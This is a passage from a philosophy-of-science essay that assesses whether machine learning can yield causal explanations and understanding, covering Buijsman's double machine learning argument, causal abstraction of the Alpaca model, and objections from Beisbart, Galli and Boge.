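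Correlated errors are a worse problem, and splitting the data doesn't fix it. Suppose doctors also give higher doses to frail patients, who have worse symptoms anyway, and nobody records frailty. If this gives *E*₁ and *E*₂ a covariance of 0.5, double machine learning returns −0.5 however many patients there are. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore interpret θ as a treatment effect only if, given *X*, nothing else links the treatment to the outcome. The method adjusts for confounders that researchers have measured and included, but it fails when confounders are unmeasured, as a predictive model does.

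Each half of the procedure is also an ordinary prediction task. The procedure becomes causal through the way researchers combine the two predictions and through the graph they use to decide what belongs in *X*. So "purpose-built" describes the whole procedure better than the networks inside it. Machine learning still helps because, as Buijsman points out, drawing on work by Baiardi and Naghi in economics, it can handle many confounders, complicated interactions and effects that differ from case to case.

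### Asthma and intensive care

Buijsman uses a hospital model reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015 to show how predictive models go wrong. The model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they got more treatment. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder that biases the estimated effect of asthma.

Intensive care is a mediator in this example, because asthma leads to intensive care, which leads to survival. It isn't a confounder by Buijsman's own definition, since a confounder would have to influence whether a patient has asthma, and intensive care doesn't cause asthma.

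As long as the hospitals kept their policy, having asthma may have lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, because patients with asthma got better treatment. So the model may have been roughly right about the total effect of asthma under that policy, but it was misleading about the direct effect, which is the effect of asthma among patients who receive the same care. Doctors need to know the direct effect when they decide whom to send home, because sending a patient home changes the care they receive.

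Buijsman's proposed remedy, double machine learning, would not fix this by itself. If analysts leave care out of *X*, they estimate the total effect, and asthma still looks protective. If they include it, they are trying to estimate the direct effect, but they also need to measure how ill patients were on arrival. Most intensive care patients without asthma are there because they are very ill, so the asthma patients beside them look healthier than they would in a fair comparison. Care is a collider, with arrows running into it from both asthma and severity. The example supports Buijsman's insistence on having a graph first much better than it supports his complaint about confounders.

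### Oil, salt and bacteria

His complete example of an explanation comes from Cao, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning-aided causal inference for unraveling chemical dispersant and salinity effects*. Clean-up crews spray chemical dispersants on oil spills, and the researchers studied how this affects the microbes that break down the oil in water of varying saltiness. As Buijsman describes it, they began with a causal graph and used double machine learning to estimate the strength of its arrows. Cao and colleagues report nine causal links to the breakdown of oil. Dispersant mainly raised the number of cells but also made them more productive, and both effects increased the amount of oil broken down.

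The average effect doesn't show that dispersant slowed the breakdown of oil in water with little salt and sped it up in very salty water. Knowing this lets us answer what-if questions of the kind Woodward asks for, such as how the result would have differed with more salt or without dispersant.

Buijsman objected that PkANN, the network that stands in for cosmological simulations, only filled in numbers, and a critic might say the same of these networks. He responds in a footnote that PkANN supplies the values of variables in an explanation, while double machine learning supplies treatment effects. The difference is real, because a treatment effect is part of the generalisation that describes how the outcome would change. But the researchers already had their graph. Buijsman gives no case in which machine learning both found the graph and measured the effects for the same phenomenon, though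 he concludes that scientists can go from observations to explanations "using nothing but machine learning and the right data".

### Who supplies the causes?

Buijsman accepts that people have to supply causal assumptions, whether by drawing the graph or by trusting that the best-scoring graph is the true one. He replies that this is no different from standard practice in causal inference. That is a good answer to anyone who trusts an economist's causal conclusions from observational data but rejects similar conclusions when a neural network made the estimates, though it is weaker if the comparison is with experiments. When researchers assign doses at random, the dose doesn't depend on severity, frailty or anything else about the patient, so they don't have to think of every confounder in advance.

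One way to check a graph, which Buijsman mentions, is to add a random extra cause, which should leave the estimated effect unchanged. This can expose an unstable estimate, but it won't reveal a missing confounder. In the drug example, the analyst who ignored severity would still get +0.2 after adding a random variable.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart objects to Buijsman. He grants that algorithms can find causal graphs and estimate treatment effects, but says that "only human attribution" identifies some variables as causally relevant to others. He compares this to a network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets. Some of the network's internal values matched Newtonian gravitational forces, but people had to recognise them as forces.

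A column of numbers stands for salinity only because someone measured salinity and labelled the column. The same is true of thermometer readings and textbook equations, and people use both to explain things. The labelling also doesn't make the causal relation a human attribution, since dispersant either speeds up the breakdown of oil or doesn't, whatever anyone calls the variables. Buijsman's argument requires only that scientists end up with an explanation they previously lacked. The objection is stronger as a point about evidence, because an algorithm finds a graph that fits and people add the assumption that its arrows are causes. In that form, it is the same as the earlier objection about assumptions.

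The quality of the evidence matters because Buijsman calls the results how-actually explanations. He does so because they give the causal relations present in the actual world "if all goes well". A graph that happens to be correct does describe how the phenomenon comes about, but scientists also need reason to believe that it is correct. Buijsman himself says that intervening in the world is the only sure way to identify causes.

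Galli (2023), in *Causal Inference from Big Data?*, shows why more data may not provide those grounds. She is replying to Wolfgang Pietsch, whose work on causal modelling with big data Buijsman extends. Suppose two conditions and an outcome always occur together or not at all. Six different causal structures fit this pattern, even if the data are complete and free of error. In some of them, changing the first condition would change the outcome, but in another it would not, because the first condition is only a side effect of the second, as a falling barometer is a side effect of the low pressure that brings a storm. All six predict equally well. Galli adds that recording further variables may only move the problem elsewhere, and names experiment as one way to solve it.

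Experiments are not always necessary to establish a cause. Epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke, though they needed many kinds of evidence supporting the same conclusion. A graph that an algorithm has found in a single data set lacks such support, and is better treated as a how-possibly explanation until it has some. The oil-spill study has a stronger claim to be a how-actually explanation, in good part because Cao and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments. They studied a salt-tolerant, oil-degrading microbe at salinities from zero to 70 grams per litre, about twice the salinity of seawater, and found that dispersant relieved the effects of high salinity.

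## What can ordinary predictive models contribute, and would it amount to understanding?

Buijsman thinks ordinary predictive networks can still help scientists find explanations. He proposes that researchers extract a structural equation model from a trained network and treat it as a hypothesis about the world. A structural equation model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes. An ordinary deep network already has this form, because each unit's value depends on the values that feed into it and no path loops back. But it has a huge number of equations, and its variables don't stand for anything people recognise. Researchers therefore look for a small set of equations that behaves like the network and has variables they can interpret.

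### Extracting a small model from a large one

Buijsman is most interested in the method of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues built on theoretical work by Beckers and Halpern. In 2023 Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave Alpaca a price and instructed it to answer yes if the price lay between two amounts and no otherwise.

The researchers begin by guessing how the network might do the task. It might check the price against the lower limit and the upper limit separately, and answer yes if the price passes both checks. The small model then has two variables between input and output, one for the result of each check. Next, they align these variables with parts of the network, which means proposing where each result is stored. Finally, they intervene on both the small model and the network, and compare what happens.

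Suppose the limits are 2 and 4 dollars. A price of 5 dollars passes the lower check but fails the upper one, and a price of 1.50 does the reverse, so the answer is no for both. The researchers run the network on 5 dollars, but overwrite the part aligned with the upper check with the values it had in the run on 1.50. In the small model, the same swap makes both checks succeed, so the answer becomes yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes, which neither price produces by itself, that is good evidence that this part of the network plays the same role as the upper check. The researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network and the small model agree.

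Buijsman reports that small models with at most two added variables captured Alpaca's behaviour in 85% of test cases and carried over well to other price limits. He calls this a promising first step. The researchers could easily think of small models to try, because everyone knows how to check whether a price lies in a range. Scientists who want to learn from a network that predicts disease or rainfall usually don't know what the small model should look like.

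Aligning the small model's variables with the network is also difficult. Single units rarely correspond to single concepts. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a unit that responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore let each variable correspond to a pattern across many units, and search for a translation between the two. They usually allow only linear translations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any translation is allowed, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of cases.

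This can happen because the early layers of a network usually preserve most of the information in the input, and a flexible enough translation can itself calculate whatever variable the small model needs from that information. A good match is therefore evidence about the network only if researchers also assume something about how networks store information. Without such an assumption, they could extract many incompatible small models from the same network. This is less damaging for Buijsman than for someone who wants to know how the network works, since he treats an extracted model only as a hypothesis. But a method that could return any hypothesis would give scientists no reason to test one before another.

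### Right about the network, wrong about the world

If the extraction succeeds, researchers might, for example, have a few equations that relate temperature to carbon dioxide and the amount of sea ice. These are variables in the physical world, so the equations can also serve as a candidate causal model of the climate. Buijsman expects most such candidates to be wrong. An accurate small model of the pneumonia network would show asthma lowering the risk of death, and one of Kawamleh's climate network would violate conservation of energy. The interventions in causal abstraction can't reveal these errors because researchers perform them on the network, not on patients or the atmosphere.

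Wolfgang Pietsch argued that data sets for causal modelling should include all or most of the relevant variables. Buijsman agrees that this may reduce the errors, but thinks it isn't enough, because a predictive model contains nothing about how its inputs affect one another. Suppose doctors randomly assign doses of a drug that works only by reducing inflammation. A network with only the dose as input will learn that higher doses go with milder symptoms. If the researchers add inflammation, a mediator, as an input, the network can predict the symptoms without the dose. The extracted model would then have an arrow from inflammation to symptoms and none from the dose. Its equation for the symptoms is correct, but anyone who treated the model as complete would conclude that the drug has no effect.

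Buijsman goes too far, however, when he says that predictive models can't be used to estimate causal effects correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues work out more carefully what we can learn from these models. They accept that the individual weights of a network don't represent anything in the world, but argue that the network as a whole does. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the average outcome for each combination of inputs. Researchers can use it to answer a question about the world if they can express the question in terms of these averages and estimate how far off the network might be.

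Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts the maths grades of Portuguese students from their grades in Portuguese and 30 other variables. Its mean squared error on new students was 8.9, against 12.4 for a linear model. They averaged its predictions over students with similar Portuguese grades, and found a clear relationship between the two subjects for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 out of 20. Outside that range there were too few students to be confident. This is a finding about the students as well as the network, but it is only an association. It doesn't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths.

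Sometimes the same network can answer the causal question too. In the earlier example of double machine learning, the symptom score was −*T* + 3*X*, plus noise, where *T* is the dose and *X* the severity of the illness, and sicker patients got higher doses. A network that predicts the score as well as possible from *T* and *X* has learned this equation. Researchers can read it in two ways:

- They can average the predictions over the patients who actually received each dose. If the variables are normally distributed, the average rises by 0.2 for each extra unit, the same misleading figure that an analyst gets by ignoring severity.
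- They can set the dose to the same value for every patient, leave severity as it is, average the predictions, and then repeat this for other doses. The average now falls by 1 for each extra unit, which is the drug's true effect.

The second procedure produces a partial dependence plot. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that it gives the causal effect if the other inputs are the right ones to adjust for and the network predicts optimally. So an ordinary predictive network can be used to find the causal effect. But researchers need to know that severity is a confounder and not a mediator before they can tell that the second average is the right one, and the network can't show them this. Real networks also don't predict optimally, which is why double machine learning is still useful.

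Buijsman proposes testing extracted models by intervening in the world and revising them in light of the results. If scientists arrive at a correct explanation this way, he thinks the network deserves part of the credit. A wrong candidate explanation can also help. For example, a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk has a reason to ask how hospitals treat patients with asthma. Buijsman notes that this approach requires scientists to find out which dependencies a network exploits, which is the kind of explainability Sullivan had hoped to do without.

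### Does the input cause the output?

Researchers who extract small models usually present them as causal models of the network. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) argues that this is strictly speaking a mistake, because a network's input does not cause its output, just as 2 and 3 do not cause 5. On his view, a network is a mathematical function that training has fitted to data. It is also software, which he follows several philosophers in treating as an abstract specification that many different machines can carry out. When a particular computer runs the network, real causes and effects occur on its chip. But if the chip malfunctions and the computer produces the wrong output, the network itself has not changed.

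A network's output still depends on its input, in that a different input could have led to a different output. Buijsman thinks this is enough for an explanation. He argues that changes to a network can satisfy Woodward's conditions for an intervention once he removes the word "cause" from them.

Without causes, however, Buijsman needs another way to say which of two things explains the other. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the flagpole, even though anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate either from the other. A causal account handles this easily, since flagpoles cause shadows and not the reverse. Mathematical dependence, however, can run both ways. For example, software can work back from a desired output to an input by calculating the smallest change to a loan application that would turn a refusal into an approval.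 Buijsman replies that any machine running the network must process the input before it produces the output, and that this order gives the explanation its direction. He acknowledges that this relies on causation in the machines, so causes still determine what explains what, even though they are no longer part of the network.

This seems to conflict with his earlier paper, *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022), which applied Woodward's causal account directly to the outputs of networks. On this account, to explain an output is to give a rule that fits the actual case and correctly covers at least one case where the output would have been different. He discusses a classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. A good explanation might be that the classifier outputs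 "banana" when an image is mostly yellow. A saliency map that highlights the shovel does not explain the label by this standard, because it shows which pixels matter but not how.

The two accounts are more compatible than their wording suggests. In 2022 Buijsman already said that the "causes" in his account concern only the relation between an algorithm's inputs and outputs, and that they may even reverse the causal order in the world, as when an algorithm calculates the height of flagpoles from their shadows. In 2026 he lists his earlier account among the causal ones and reinterprets such explanations. He keeps the rule and the counterfactual cases but gives up the claim that the dependence is causal. This change makes little difference to what the explanations tell us about the world. Even if the colour of the shovel did cause the label, the rule about yellow would explain only the label,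 not what makes something a banana.

In *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, Durán, who wrote the 2024 handbook chapter with Buijsman, criticises the 2022 account and a similar one by Watson and Floridi. He thinks both make progress on how an algorithm generates its output but fall short on why it does so. He raises two issues: how to identify the dependence relations that do the explaining, and factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true.

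The first issue is a difficulty for Buijsman because a rule can fit a network's outputs without being the rule the network follows. For example, the classifier may respond to a curved yellow edge, which mostly yellow images tend to have. Causal abstraction is an attempt to settle such questions by intervening inside the network, but it depends on choosing a sensible alignment. As for factivity, Buijsman requires the rule to be at least approximately true of the network, but that doesn't make the network's output true. If a network labels a benign mole as cancerous, researchers can't explain why the mole is cancerous, but they may correctly explain why the network gave it that label.

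### From explanation to understanding

Buijsman's arguments are about explanation, and having an explanation is not yet understanding. A student can copy out a correct explanation of the tides and be unable to do anything with it. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart lists what explanatory understanding requires, in terms broad enough to suit several theories:

- There is an explanation, which contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and leaves out irrelevant information.
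- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The scientist accepts it.
- She can reason with it, for instance by working out what would happen if the facts were slightly different.
- She has a justification for accepting it.

Beisbart applies these conditions to a scientist who has trained a network and uses it to predict, say, a thunderstorm. He asks whether she then understands why the storm occurs. He restates the network's calculation as an argument with two premises. The first is that the atmosphere was in a certain state at an earlier time, and the second is that its later state depends on the earlier one in the way the network's function describes. Whether she understands the storm depends on the second premise. It might break down into laws of nature or facts about causes, or it might only summarise correlations, and the scientist can't tell which from knowing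 how to train the network and seeing that it predicts well. With a traditional simulation she could tell, because its programmers wrote the equations of fluid motion into it.

So scientists usually don't know whether a network contains an explanation, and Beisbart argues that most of the other conditions then fail too. A scientist can trust that the network contains a correct explanation, much as someone can trust that a friend knows where the party is, but she can't reason with an explanation she has never seen. She could answer what-if questions by running the network on different inputs, but then only she and the computer together would have that ability.

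Beisbart describes an apparent exception, Lemos and colleagues' network for the orbits of the planets, as a case of "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed its connections to represent forces between bodies.

Like Buijsman, Beisbart thinks low link uncertainty doesn't remove the problem, because a network can be shown to track the correlations in its target without anyone knowing whether it contains anything that would explain them.

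Beisbart limits his negative verdict to scientists who know little about their network and use it for a single prediction. He grants that networks can help in a longer inquiry, in which scientists run a network on many inputs to see which ones make a difference. Knüsel and Baumberger did something similar when they ran their climate model with and without human influences. Such a comparison identifies a cause only if the chosen input doesn't vary with some other cause that the model leaves out. Scientists already have to know a good deal about the phenomenon to tell whether this condition is met.

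The philosopher Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, describes three ways such an inquiry might lead to understanding. Scientists can study how a network makes its predictions and learn a new way of approaching the phenomenon. They can use what they learn about the network to build a separate, explanatory model that reproduces its predictions. Or they can try to learn from the predictions directly, without explaining the network. Boge agrees with Räz and Beisbart that this last route gives a significantly weaker kind of understanding, objectual rather than explanatory. The associations that Freiesleben and colleagues extract from a network also give only this weaker kind unless researchers add causal assumptions, even though extracting them requires interpreting the network.

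Buijsman's extraction comes closest to the second route. Boge cautions that researchers have so far tried this route on data they already understood well, and that it may be much harder with unfamiliar data.

An extracted model best meets those of Beisbart's conditions that the original network meets least well. Its assumptions are explicit, and it has few enough variables that a scientist can work through what-if questions in her head. If its equations describe causes, it has the form of an explanation. But she has no good reason yet to think it is correct, so she should accept it only as a hypothesis. Experiments could provide that reason. As Sullivan would expect, the remaining obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence about the world, although she had to make the network less opaque to get this far.

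A result from double machine learning can meet all five conditions. In the oil-spill study, the explanation consists of the causal graph and the estimated effects, which a scientist can reason with. Her justification comes from the reasons for trusting the graph and from the laboratory experiments. The predictive models inside the procedure can remain opaque because the explanation lies outside them. Beisbart's negative conclusion doesn't apply here, since it concerns networks that scientists train for prediction without building in much knowledge of the subject.

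The understanding may still be modest. If the effect varies with many other variables in a complicated way, the estimates could become as hard to reason with as the original network. Even a simple, correct estimate may not reveal the mechanism that Jensen asks for.
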